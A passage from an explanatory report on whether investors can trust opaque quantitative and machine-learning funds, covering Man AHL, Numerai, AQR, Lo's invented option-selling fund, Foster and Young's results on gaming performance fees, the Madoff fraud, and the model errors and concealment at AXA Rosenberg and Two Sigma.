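But small trades barely move prices, so a strategy that profits with a small stake may not profit with a large one. The stake is also largest just after a run of good results, so if those results were luck, the most money is at risk when the luck ends. And many of Man's algorithms failed, so the famous one's success is partly a result of selection.

Machine learning's half share of the profits is also hard to interpret. If it controlled 10 per cent of the assets, it earned nine times as much per dollar as the rest of the fund. The model may have been very good, it may have taken more risk, or the other strategies may have had a poor year. Man declined to discuss performance. Bloomberg reports that Dimension gained almost 15 per cent in the three years to June 2017, or just under 5 per cent a year, nearly double the hedge fund average.

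Man's engineers also capped the system's exposure and volatility, and a person checked unusual trades before they went through. Another tool helped engineers work out afterwards why the system had made a decision. Man first tried new models with seed capital, money set aside for research. In 2016 it was still testing deep learning this way, though other machine-learning models were already trading clients' money, according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016).

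Man's executives often recounted a trade from August 2015, when worries about China's economy caused a sell-off. The system had bet on a fall, took its profit, and bought after US markets had dropped about 3 per cent. Granger said nobody had programmed it to buy dips and it had learned to do so from earlier sell-offs. So the staff could explain at least some trades in hindsight, and this one sounds much like an ordinary reversal trade. If prices had kept falling, the same purchase would have lost money, and only the cap on exposure would have limited the loss.

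Martin Lueck, one of AHL's founders, would not have made Granger's choice. He left Man in 1995, partly because he wanted to tell investors more about what drove the models, which he says were "a black box" to them. AHL mostly followed trends at the time, so those models were probably secret rather than inscrutable. Lueck now objects to inscrutable models too, and said in April 2026 that he wouldn't put his name on a system if he had "no idea why it took these positions", according to the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*. He is happy for language models to organise data and run tests, but wants a researcher to start with a hypothesis. Man has given AI a larger role. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) describes a system at another Man unit that generates signals, writes the code and runs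 the backtests.

### Numerai's hidden data and staked forecasts

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund that Richard Craib founded in 2015, went much further than Man in doing without explanations. It gives data on thousands of stocks to anyone who wants to predict their returns. Until recently it hid the companies' names, the dates and the meaning of each column, as Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage* describes. A modeller could find that a high number in some column tended to precede good returns, but couldn't tell whether the column measured debt, momentum or something else, and so couldn't pass Lebron's five-minute test.

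The modellers send back one number for each stock. According to Numerai's *FAQ*, the firm does not see how they arrived at their predictions unless they choose to upload the model. So only Numerai knows what the data mean, and usually only the modeller knows how the model uses them.

Numerai relies on forecasts of returns that haven't happened yet, so modellers can't overfit to them. But as Numerai's *Staking* points out, "any submission can be accidentally right". Modellers who want to influence the fund therefore have to stake NMR, a cryptocurrency that Numerai created, on their own predictions. The fund ignores predictions with no money behind them. Under the rules for rounds since 6 November 2026, Numerai scores each set of predictions over 60 trading days and then adjusts the stake:

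gain or loss = stake × (8 × accuracy score + 32 × originality score)

The accuracy score measures how well the predictions matched the stocks' later returns, and the originality score measures how much they added to what the other models had predicted. With a stake of 10 NMR, an accuracy score of 0.01 and an originality score of 0.005, the modeller gains 2.4 NMR. An equally accurate modeller with an originality score of zero gains 0.8 NMR. A modeller can lose the whole stake but can't gain more than twice its value. Numerai destroys the tokens that modellers lose, so it doesn't profit directly from bad forecasts.

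The fund trades on an average of the predictions, weighted by stake. If one modeller stakes 30 NMR and rates a stock 0.8, and another stakes 10 and rates it 0.4, the combined rating is 0.7. If the first then loses half the stake and the second gains half, both have 15 NMR, and the same ratings average 0.6. Influence shifts towards modellers who have predicted well, without anyone having to explain why their predictions worked. But stakes also depend on how much money modellers have and how much they are willing to risk, so a wealthy person with a bad model can keep a lot of influence until losses shrink the stake.

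Live scoring doesn't eliminate data mining either. Numerai also scores predictions without a stake, and it sensibly advises beginners to start that way. Someone could enter 50 worthless models for free, wait a few months and stake money on the one that did best. Its good record would be luck, though the modeller would then risk losing the stake in later rounds. Live scoring also produces independent evidence slowly. Numerai's *Getting Started* says that new data come out five days a week, but the forecasts cover 60 days, so a year contains only about four periods that don't overlap. The large number of stocks in each round partly makes up for this.

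Numerai tries to protect its fund from crowding by removing its exposure to the overall market and to as many common factors as it can, including momentum. This should help in a week like the one in August 2007, but Numerai can't remove a shared exposure that nobody has thought to measure.

In October 2026 Numerai partly lifted the secrecy around its data by including real stock identifiers in its *v6.0 Dataset* (2026). A modeller can now look up the companies a model ranks highly and try to work out why, although the scoring formula gives no credit for an explanation. Many of the contestants may be AI agents, which can now do the research, build the models and submit the predictions on their own.

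### Numerai's good and bad years

Numerai lost 17 per cent in 2023 and gained about 25 per cent in 2024, according to Benzinga's *Numerai Secures Up To $500M Commitment From JPMorgan Asset Management*. An investor who stayed in the fund for both years made about 4 per cent in total.

Numerai reports a return of 25.45 per cent after fees for 2024, with one losing month and a Sharpe ratio of 2.75. It calculated the ratio with a risk-free rate of zero. Treasury bills paid about 5 per cent that year, and subtracting this lowers the ratio to about 2.2, which is probably still far too high as a guide to the future. The published figures imply a volatility of about 9.3 per cent. With that volatility and an expected return of 25 per cent, the fund would lose 17 per cent, as it did in 2023, about once in 450,000 years. Either the fund changed a great deal between 2023 and 2024, or 2024 was a lucky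 year.

Numerai's FAQ says that the firm doesn't disclose the fund's performance, but the firm did disclose the results of the fund's best year.

Money came in quickly after that year. In August 2025 JPMorgan's asset management arm secured the right to invest up to $500 million. By then Numerai managed $450 million, up from $60 million three years earlier. In November a group led by university endowments put $30 million into the company itself, valuing it at $500 million (Numerai, 2025). Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that assets passed $900 million by December 2026 and that the firm plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. The announcement gave no return for 2025 or 2026. JPMorgan may have seen much more than the public has. The growth in assets shows that investors trust the fund, but it isn't independent evidence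 of an edge.

### What AQR handed over to machines

AQR adopted machine learning late. Its co-founder Cliff Asness had worried about it, particularly where data are limited, according to the Risk.net article *AQR’s Cliff Asness*. By April 2025 machine learning was producing about a fifth of the signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, and the firm was raising outside money for two machine-learning strategies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

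In *Cliff Asness*, a June 2025 Morningstar podcast interview, Asness describes how AQR used to weight factors such as cheapness and momentum. He and other senior researchers tried to base about half of each decision on the factor's results and half on whether it made sense. The second half was meant to prevent data mining. For example, Asness wouldn't bet on a rule that times the market by who wins the Super Bowl, however good its record.

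Machines now do much of the weighting. Asness says the first method AQR used was a mechanical form of Bayesian updating. For example, suppose the researchers expect a factor to earn 4 per cent a year, give or take 2, and it then averages 1 per cent over nine years with a volatility of 9 per cent. The standard error of that average is 9/√9, or 3 per cent. Each estimate gets a weight of one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

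new estimate = (4/2² + 1/3²) / (1/2² + 1/3²) ≈ 3.1 per cent

A person who loved the factor might have kept it at 4 per cent, and one who had just lost money on it might have dropped it. Asness thinks people can't help imposing a bit of their own philosophy on such decisions, and he expects the machines' results to be less streaky.

He told Morningstar that this works only if the researchers start with factors they already believe in, because letting a machine invent its own factors would lead to bad overfitting. But in the same month he told the Financial Times that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines", and admitted that it was trading on patterns its researchers sometimes couldn't explain. The two statements are compatible if the machines mostly find complicated combinations of sensible factors. AQR would then still require an explanation for each factor it puts into a model, but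 no longer for every pattern it trades on.

Asness said it had been easier to make the change in a very good period. He conceded that in a bad one the strategy would probably be "a little harder to explain" to investors, but he thought the change was clearly worth it.

AQR's own history suggests that losing the explanation could matter more than a little. Its funds did badly in the years up to late 2020, when expensive shares kept beating cheap ones. Asness could tell clients what had gone wrong and point to the gap in valuations as a reason to expect a recovery. Clients who disagreed could check the gap themselves. If an unexplained combination of signals loses money for three years, the firm may have nothing to show clients except the backtest and their account balances.

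There hasn't been much performance to explain so far. AQR's multi-strategy fund returned 19.6 per cent in 2025, and a Bridgewater fund that relies mainly on machine learning made 11 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Only about a fifth of AQR's signals came from machine learning that spring, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much it contributed. In OSV's *Surviving the Meme Stock Bubble*, Asness says of good years that "there's a lot of randomness to this".

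### What the substitutes protect against

All three firms use several safeguards, but they lean on different ones.

| Safeguard | Clearest example | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small first stakes | Man AHL | Models that fail early | The edge disappears after the stake has grown |
| Live scoring | Numerai | Overfitted models | It takes years to notice that a slow strategy has stopped working |
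| Limits on positions | Man AHL | A single disastrous bet | Small losses continue for a long time |
| Combining many signals | Numerai and AQR | Bad luck with one signal | The signals fail together |

A firm can use all the safeguards in the table without knowing why a model works, and LTCM's collapse showed that it needs them just as much when it does know. A sceptic like Lueck could accept all of them and still want a hypothesis, because none can detect a danger that hasn't yet affected prices.

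### Machine-learning funds against other funds

These three firms became well known partly because they did well. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) provides broader evidence, covering US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. (This is Shuang Chen, not the Andrew Chen who compared mined and published signals.) The paper counts a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentions using AI techniques to make predictions and generate signals.

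NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that the AI-driven funds beat the others by about 0.5 per cent a month, or 6 per cent a year, before 2017. Since then the difference has been statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that adopted AI early also lost their lead. Much the same happened to published stock signals, and competition is a plausible cause in both cases.

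The researchers also compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same firm, in case better firms were more likely to use AI. The AI-driven funds outperformed the others by about 0.35 per cent a month. But Man AHL's history illustrates a weakness in this comparison. If a firm tests ten systems in private and offers clients only the ones that made money, its AI-driven funds will have good early records even if none of the ten has an edge.

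Hedge fund databases have similar problems, because funds choose whether to report and tend to join after good years and stop after bad ones. LeCompte summarises a study by Kaiser and Haberfelner that estimated three of these biases for 2002 to 2010. Leaving out dead funds added 2.8 per cent a year to average returns, missing the final losses of funds that had stopped reporting added 2.3, and filling in good results from before a fund joined added 0.7. Together, these biases almost equal the early lead of the AI-driven funds. But they inflate the returns of both groups, so they could explain the lead only if they were far larger among AI-driven funds, which might be true of small new funds with an experimental method.

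Another difficulty is that the study compares funds that advertise AI with funds that don't, which is only a rough substitute for comparing opaque models with explained ones. Funds write their own descriptions, so a secretive firm may use machine learning for years without mentioning it. A fund may also use machine learning in a model that its staff understand.

The August 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) reported crowding among AI-driven funds, whose returns moved together more than those of other funds. The 2026 version reports the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.021 between AI-driven funds and 0.124 between the rest. If every fund had a volatility of 10 per cent, an equal mix of 50 AI-driven funds would have a volatility of about 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for 50 others. The lower volatility would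 be valuable to investors even without higher returns. But a result that reversed within a year needs confirmation, and an average over many years is little guide to what these funds would do in a week when several of them had to sell at once.

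## Judging a fund from its track record

Man AHL, Numerai and AQR can at least watch what their models trade. Their clients mostly see monthly returns, which makes it hard to tell whether a fund has an edge, has been lucky, or is taking a risk that hasn't caused losses yet. Some fund managers have also occasionally made up their returns.

### How much a record can show

The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of years, so a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, while a fund with a ratio of 2 needs one year. Few investors will wait 16 years, and the staff and the strategy will probably have changed by then.

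Investors also tend to look at funds because they have done well, which makes it more likely that the record is due to luck. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that if no manager has any skill, the best of five funds will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 on average in a single year, and the best of 30 will have 2.04. A longer record lowers the ratio, to about 1 for the best of 30 funds after four years, but the best fund's t-statistic is still about 2. Among 10,000 funds without skill, the highest t-statistic would typically be about 3.9.

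All of this assumes that returns roughly follow a bell curve. A manager can choose a strategy whose returns don't.

### Capital Decimation Partners

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and simulated its returns with real market prices from 1992 to 1999.

| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
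| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.94 over eight years gives a t-statistic of about 5.5, so ordinary luck is a poor explanation for the returns. But the fund just sells put options on the S&P 500 every month, without making any forecasts. A put pays its owner if the index is below a set level, the strike price, on the expiry date, so the seller is insuring the owner against a fall in the market. Lo's fund sells puts with strikes about 7 per cent below the current index and no more than three months to expiry, and it sells as many as its capital allows under the exchange's collateral rules.

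The fund made its first trade in December 1991, when it had $10 million and the index stood at 387. It sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 that expired in March. Each contract covered 100 times the index and brought in $462.50, for a total of about $1.06 million. The index rose, and the fund made 8.1 per cent in its first month. If the index had been at 312 in March, about 19 per cent lower, the fund would have owed the buyers about $11 million, all of its capital plus the money from the sale. The index had fallen by about 20 per cent in a single day in October 1987.

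No fall that large happened during the simulation. In August and September 1998, as LTCM was collapsing, Lo's fund lost 18.3 and 16.2 per cent. It then made 27.0 and 22.8 per cent in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3 per cent. An investor who checked how the fund had performed in a crisis would probably have been reassured.

Waiting for more returns is not a practical way to measure this kind of risk. Lo works out how long it would take to estimate the chance of a rare event from how often it has happened. If the true chance is 5 per cent a year and the estimate should have a standard error of 1 percentage point, the answer is:

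0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years

Selling insurance against crashes is fine if everyone involved understands the risk. Insurers sell hurricane coverage and hold capital for the bad years, and Sinclair's trade in VIX futures is similar. But clients of Capital Decimation Partners would pay hedge fund fees for a simple rule, and they could invest far more than they can afford to lose because of the fund's high Sharpe ratio.

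Anyone who saw the fund's holdings would spot the problem at once, so Lo designed a second fund that owns no options. It trades 500 stocks, and he shows its weekly positions in one of them. The stock starts at $40, and the fund owns 7,057 shares, worth about $282,000. When the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in the third week, the fund increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013, then sells most of them as the price recovers. These trades look like Renaissance's reversal trades, which have a good explanation.

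The purchases and sales copy the gains and losses of selling a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike of $25. If the price drifted down to $15 over the two years, the fund would end up with close to 10 million shares and a loss of about $100 million on this one stock. A complete list of today's holdings doesn't reveal this risk, because it comes from the trades the rule will make later.

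### Imitating a skilled manager

A manager who accepts a 10 per cent chance of ruin every year, at fair odds, will earn about 11 per cent (1/0.9 − 1) above the safe rate in each year the fund survives. The fund has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five years and a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. If 100 managers with no skill did this, about 35 would have an excellent ten-year record with no losing years.

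Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, describe how an invented manager called Oz could earn large fees by betting that an unlikely event won't happen. Oz has a doctorate in physics and $100 million from rich acquaintances. He picks an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening within the year, such as a severe hurricane hitting Florida, and sells 110 million options that each pay $1 if it does. At 10 cents each, the options bring in $11 million. He puts $110 million into Treasury bills at 4 per cent to cover the possible payout, and spends the remaining $1 million on computer terminals and "a few geeks to sit in front of them". If the event doesn't happen, the fund has made 15.4 per cent before expenses. Oz then collects more than $3 million by charging the usual hedge fund fee of 2 per cent of the assets plus 20 per cent of the profit above a benchmark.

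Oz may be honest and believe that the event is less likely than market prices imply, but his clients would still lose their money.

Foster and Young prove a general version in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007). Suppose a skilled manager beats a benchmark by the factors x₁, x₂ and so on, where 1.1 means 10 per cent extra in that year. A manager with no skill who can trade options at fair prices can produce exactly the same series with a probability of at least:

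1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)

The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. For ten years at 1.1, the probability is 38.6 per cent.

The theorem also covers fees under any contract in which the manager never has to pay the clients, whatever the bonus formula. The imitator's expected fees, as a fraction of the money he can expect to deliver, are at least as large as the skilled manager's. In Foster and Young's example, a $100 million fund charges the usual fees for ten years while safe bonds pay 5 per cent. A manager who can earn 10 per cent extra collects more than $80 million, and the imitator collects more than $40 million on average. By the same figures, the imitator's clients end up with about $104 million on average, when they could have had $163 million by holding the bonds.

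Foster and Young consider four common proposals for fixing the contract.

- **Paying a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak.** The imitator's fund rises every year until it collapses, so he always qualifies.
- **Delaying the bonus until the end.** After ten years the imitator is due $43.3 million if the fund has survived. Foster and Young give this as the expected bonus, but it should be multiplied by the 38.6 per cent chance of survival, which gives about $16.7 million. That is still a lot of money for no skill, and he collects the 2 per cent fee along the way.
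- **Making managers invest their own money in the fund.** At fair odds the imitator's own stake neither gains nor loses on average, so he still comes out ahead by the fees. He may also be able to cancel the risk with trades elsewhere.
- **Fining managers for bad results.** A fine large enough to deter a risk-neutral imitator, one who cares only about the average outcome, also deters the skilled manager.

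Suppose each manager has to deposit $10 million for ten years and forfeits it if the fund collapses. Ignoring interest, the imitator has a 38.6 per cent chance of collecting the fee and a 61.4 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so he should take part only if the fee is more than $15.9 million. The skilled manager won't lose the deposit, but he could have turned that $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it himself, so he also needs a fee of more than $15.9 million.

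This assumes that a skilled manager always has room to invest more money, but Medallion doesn't. A deposit would cost such a fund very little, so it could agree to a fine that would deter an imitator. Many imitators would also be more cautious than the theorem assumes, although Foster and Young note that one person could spread the risk by starting several funds with independent bets.

The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Delayed bonuses and clawbacks, which make managers return earlier bonuses, won't solve the problem unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. Lo's second fund suggests that disclosing positions without the strategy may not be enough.

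But a record can be so good that an unskilled manager would be very unlikely to imitate it. At fair odds, such a manager has at most a one in *n* chance of growing a fund to *n* times what the safe asset would have produced. Medallion's yearly returns before fees compound to almost four million times the starting amount. Even if safe interest had tripled the money over the same period, an imitator's chance of matching this would be less than one in a million. So if Medallion really earned those returns, imitation explains them about as poorly as luck does.

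### Madoff's false explanation

Bernard Madoff's explanation for his returns would easily have passed Lebron's five-minute test. He said he used a "split-strike conversion". *The Madoff Case*, a website about the fraud, describes this as buying shares in large companies, buying puts on a share index and selling calls on it. A call pays its owner if the index ends above the strike price. Suppose the shares cost $100, the put has a strike of 95 and the call has a strike of 105. Ignoring the prices of the options, the investor can't gain or lose more than $5.

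This is a real and fairly common strategy, but Madoff wasn't using it. In December 2008 he confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager uses some clients' deposits to pay other clients who withdraw money. The ABA Journal puts the scheme's size at $65 billion.

Madoff's explanation reassured some investors, but it also gave sceptics something to test. In the example above, the investor loses about 3 per cent when the market falls 3 per cent, because neither option pays. Returns from such a strategy should therefore move with the market most of the time. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) describes a complaint that a hedge fund manager made in May 2003 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The manager said that Madoff's returns had shown no correlation with the stock market in over ten years and that nobody else could reproduce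 them. Kotz was the SEC's inspector general and had investigated how the agency missed the fraud.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC versions of a detailed complaint about Bernard Madoff in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic number of options. Suppose the index is at 500 and each contract covers 100 times that, or $50,000. A manager who wants to protect $10 billion of shares needs 200,000 puts. Anyone can look up how many such contracts exist on the exchange, and if there are fewer than 200,000, the manager can't have bought that many there.

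Madoff could in theory have traded privately with banks instead of on exchanges. Employees of Renaissance Technologies, which had money with Madoff, considered this in emails that SEC examiners found in 2004. They concluded that the exchanges didn't have enough volume for his trades and that he couldn't conceivably have found a counterparty for private trades of that size. Renaissance was willing to trade on its own signals without knowing why they worked, but it could see that its own trades had taken place.

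These sceptics used public information and asked who was on the other side of Madoff's trades, as Lebron recommends. They didn't need to know how he supposedly chose them. Hedgeweek's account of the hedge fund manager's complaint mentions an even simpler warning sign, that Madoff's auditor was a related party.

### Why the supervisors missed it

Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and carried out two investigations and three examinations. Kotz found that it never once confirmed his trading with an independent third party, though it came close several times:

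- In 1992 the staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of who holds US shares. They got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, the staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data, then decided it would take too long to go through the answer and didn't send it.
- In the other, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to settle trades replied that his account had no activity in the period. The official who received the reply didn't follow it up, and the examiners under him said he never showed it to them.
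- In the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, the staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and took no further steps.

The SEC's examiners were often inexperienced, and they concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, which is a different offence. In 2004 and 2005, two offices examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it. Examiners who caught him in contradictions usually asked him to explain them and accepted his answer. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, many believed that he timed the market by "gut feel" after observing the trading room.

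Madoff expected a phone call to the Depository Trust Company to expose him. "I thought it was the end, game over," he told the inspector general's office, the ABA Journal reports. The SEC's staff had legal powers that private investors lacked, but they spent much of their time asking for explanations when they could have asked other firms for records. Their failure also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some of them.

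The SEC now collects more information about private funds through Form PF. Regulators previously had limited visibility into these funds, the SEC told Congress in a 2025 report (SEC, 2025). But in 2026 the SEC proposed removing some of the form's questions about trading and clearing, and simplifying what large hedge fund advisers report about their counterparties. Funds fill in the form themselves, so a fraudster could lie on it, but a supervisor can contact the counterparties it names to check the answers.

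### Who values Medallion's assets

Outsiders have much less information about Medallion. Investment advisers in the US file another document, Form ADV, which is public. In it, they report whether each fund has an annual audit and what share of its assets an unrelated party values. According to Bawa, Renaissance's July 2026 filing puts that share at zero for Medallion. The share for its equities fund is reportedly 99 per cent. Two Sigma, another quantitative firm, reports 100 per cent for one of its funds, according to HedgeFundsList's *Two Sigma Fund, LP*. The SEC doesn't check these figures before publication. Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020) begins with a notice that no regulator has approved or verified the contents.

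A figure of zero isn't evidence of fraud. Most of Medallion's investors work at the firm, and some can see the trades. The fund also deals mainly in assets with public market prices, so anyone with the list of holdings could easily work out their value, but outsiders can't confirm that the list is right.

Medallion's trading has left traces that Madoff's didn't. Banks owned the stocks behind its basket options, and a Senate subcommittee counted its trades. This evidence makes it very unlikely that the trading is imaginary, but it doesn't confirm the 66 per cent average return. Medallion's record is therefore strong evidence that unexplained signals can make money, though somewhat weaker than an independently valued record with the same returns would be.

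If an unrelated party values nearly all of the equities fund's assets, clients can be fairly confident that a reported gain or loss is real, but that doesn't help them decide whether the model has an edge.

### Checks that don't require understanding the model

An outsider can confirm quite a lot about an inscrutable or secret model if the manager cooperates, and some things even if the manager doesn't.

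| What to confirm | Who can confirm it | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The assets exist | The bank that holds them, and an independent auditor | A Ponzi scheme |
| The trades took place | Clearing houses and counterparties | Invented trades |
| The claimed volume is possible | Anyone with public exchange data | Madoff's options |
| The valuations are fair | An unrelated valuation firm | Inflated returns |
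| What a market crash would cost | Anyone who can run the model on invented prices | Both of Lo's funds |

The first four checks can establish that a record is genuine. Capital Decimation Partners and Oz would pass all four because their assets, trades and returns are real. Only the last would expose them, but it is also the check managers are most likely to resist, because someone who can run a model as often as they like may be able to copy it.

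Lo wanted investors to be able to see a fund's risks without learning its trade secrets. A third party trusted by both sides could run the fund's model on price histories invented by the investor and report only the gains and losses. In one history, the market might fall by 20 per cent in a day. In another, a single stock might slide from $40 to $15 over two years, and Lo's disguised fund would keep buying all the way down. The investor would see the loss without learning the rule, but only if someone had thought to include a slow decline as well as a crash.

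## Faults hidden in working models: AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

Lo's invented funds took hidden risks on purpose, but a fund can also take them by accident when its code doesn't do what its managers think it does. AXA Rosenberg, a California firm that invested for institutions, relied for more than two years on a model in which a programming error had disabled an important risk control. The error cost clients about $217 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The firm settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

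### A missing conversion

Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, designed the model and wrote its original code. The model had three parts. The alpha model judged companies by their earnings and valuation. The risk model estimated the risk specific to each stock and the common factor risks it shared with other stocks, such as those in the same industry or country. The optimizer balanced the outputs of these two models and recommended a portfolio for each client.

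In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some parts of the risk model sent their figures as decimals and others as percentages. The optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals, but it didn't. An industry risk of 20 per cent, sent as 0.20, would have counted as 0.2 per cent.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into 100 stocks. Each stock has a volatility of 30 per cent of its own, and each industry adds another 20 per cent that all its stocks share. The stocks' own risks mostly cancel out, leaving 30/√100, or 3 per cent. The industry risk doesn't cancel if all the stocks are in one industry:

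true volatility = √(3² + 20²) = 20.2 per cent

volatility with the error = √(3² + 0.2²) = 3.0 per cent

If the fund spreads the stocks evenly over ten industries that move independently, the true volatility is much lower, but the faulty figure is the same.

| Portfolio of 100 stocks | True volatility | Volatility with the error |
|---|---|---|
| All in one industry | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Spread over ten industries | 7.0% | 3.0% |

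An optimizer with this error would rate the two portfolios as equally safe and choose the one with the higher expected return. Cheap companies are often in the same few industries, so an alpha model that favours low valuations could easily steer the optimizer towards the first portfolio.

### Why returns were a poor way to find it

The firm ran simulations before it released the new risk model, but these didn't reveal the error, and no independent reviewer checked the two programmers' code. After the release, the firm had to rely on noticing something wrong with the portfolios.

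Suppose the error cost a portfolio 1 per cent a year, and its return relative to its benchmark had a volatility of 5 per cent. The shortfall would take 100 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. The error also entered the model shortly before the financial crisis, when a portfolio could do badly for many other reasons. A direct test would have revealed the error much sooner. A programmer could have given the optimizer the one-industry portfolio, worked out by hand that its volatility should be 20.2 per cent, and seen the program report 3.0 per cent.

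Clients complained that their portfolios were underperforming and had too much money in certain industries. A client could have estimated the cost of this concentration. For example, if a portfolio has 20 per cent in an industry that makes up 10 per cent of the benchmark, and the industry returns 30 percentage points less than the rest of the market, the extra holding costs about 3 points of return. But this calculation can't show whether the model was designed to make that bet.

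### How the firm hid the error

In June 2009 an employee got unexpected results when he compared the 2007 risk model with a newer version. He traced them to the missing conversion and wanted to fix it immediately. Rosenberg refused, saying the correction should wait for the new risk model, and told everyone who knew about the error to keep quiet, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). When the employee asked whether the global chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21 per cent of the company and received part of the fees that clients paid.

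A team in London had meanwhile been testing the model because clients had complained. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of Rosenberg's colleagues admitted that it existed. On 24 September the firm's investment committee approved a change that corrected the model for US-managed portfolios, though some members didn't know it fixed a mistake. In early October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. The remaining portfolios got the correction in late October and early November.

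When a client asked about poor performance in July 2009, the firm blamed market volatility. In August it told another client that the controls on common factor risk were working. The chief executive didn't learn of the error until late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. After an internal investigation, the firm told the SEC about the error on 31 March 2010, at the end of the first day of an examination at its offices. Clients learned of it two weeks later, three years after it had entered the model.

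Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, estimated the extra exposure the error had given each portfolio every month, and what that exposure had earned or lost. It found losses in 608 of 1,421 portfolios, an average of about $357,000 each. Some of the others may have gained, since an unintended bet on an industry can also make money. AXA Rosenberg repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The SEC (2012) later noted that these were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

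### An explained strategy with the wrong code

AXA Rosenberg's strategy was easy to explain. It bought companies that looked cheap and tried not to bet too heavily on any one industry. Lebron would have had few objections, and the reasoning was as good after April 2007 as before. Asking why the strategy should work would therefore not have revealed the error. Finding it required verification, or checking that the code does what its makers claim.

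The explanation was still somewhat useful because it told clients what a correctly working portfolio should look like. A firm that claims to control industry risk should not have large unintended industry bets, and the London team started from complaints about such bets. Madoff's sceptics used his explanation similarly. But clients needed people with access to the code to find the cause, and some of those people were hiding it.

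Even inside AXA Rosenberg, only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the model's code. Renaissance, by contrast, let all its staff read every line of its code, though it couldn't explain many of its signals. Renaissance could still have missed an error like AXA Rosenberg's, but more people could have found it, and it would have been harder for one person to hide.

### Changes to live models at Two Sigma

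AXA Rosenberg released its model with the error already in it. At Two Sigma, a New York quantitative firm, the problem was that staff could change models after release. Employees warned senior management about this access, but the firm didn't put effective safeguards in place until its investment results had suffered, according to Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*. Staff knew of the weakness by March 2019, according to the SEC's January 2025 order, but the firm didn't deal with it until August 2023.

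Between 2021 and 2023, one Two Sigma employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models. As a result, some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million that they shouldn't have. The firm repaid the losses and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that some of the gains went to funds in which the firm's employees invest.

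In September 2025 the authorities brought civil and criminal charges against Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu told the firm his models made unique forecasts, but that he had secretly changed them so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

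Copied forecasts are a problem because firms combine models to reduce risk. Suppose two independent models each have a volatility of 10 per cent, and a firm puts half its money into each. The combined volatility is 10/√2, or about 7.1 per cent, so a firm that wants 10 per cent can use leverage to make all its positions 41 per cent larger. If the second model is secretly a copy of the first, their gains and losses don't offset each other, and the larger positions have a volatility of 14.1 per cent instead of the intended 10. In a good year, the extra risk would only make the firm's profits larger.

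In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once released. It says he made further changes to hide what he had done when the firm uncovered the scheme. His pay for 2022 was about $23 million, and West Side Spirit puts the profit from his models at $470 million.

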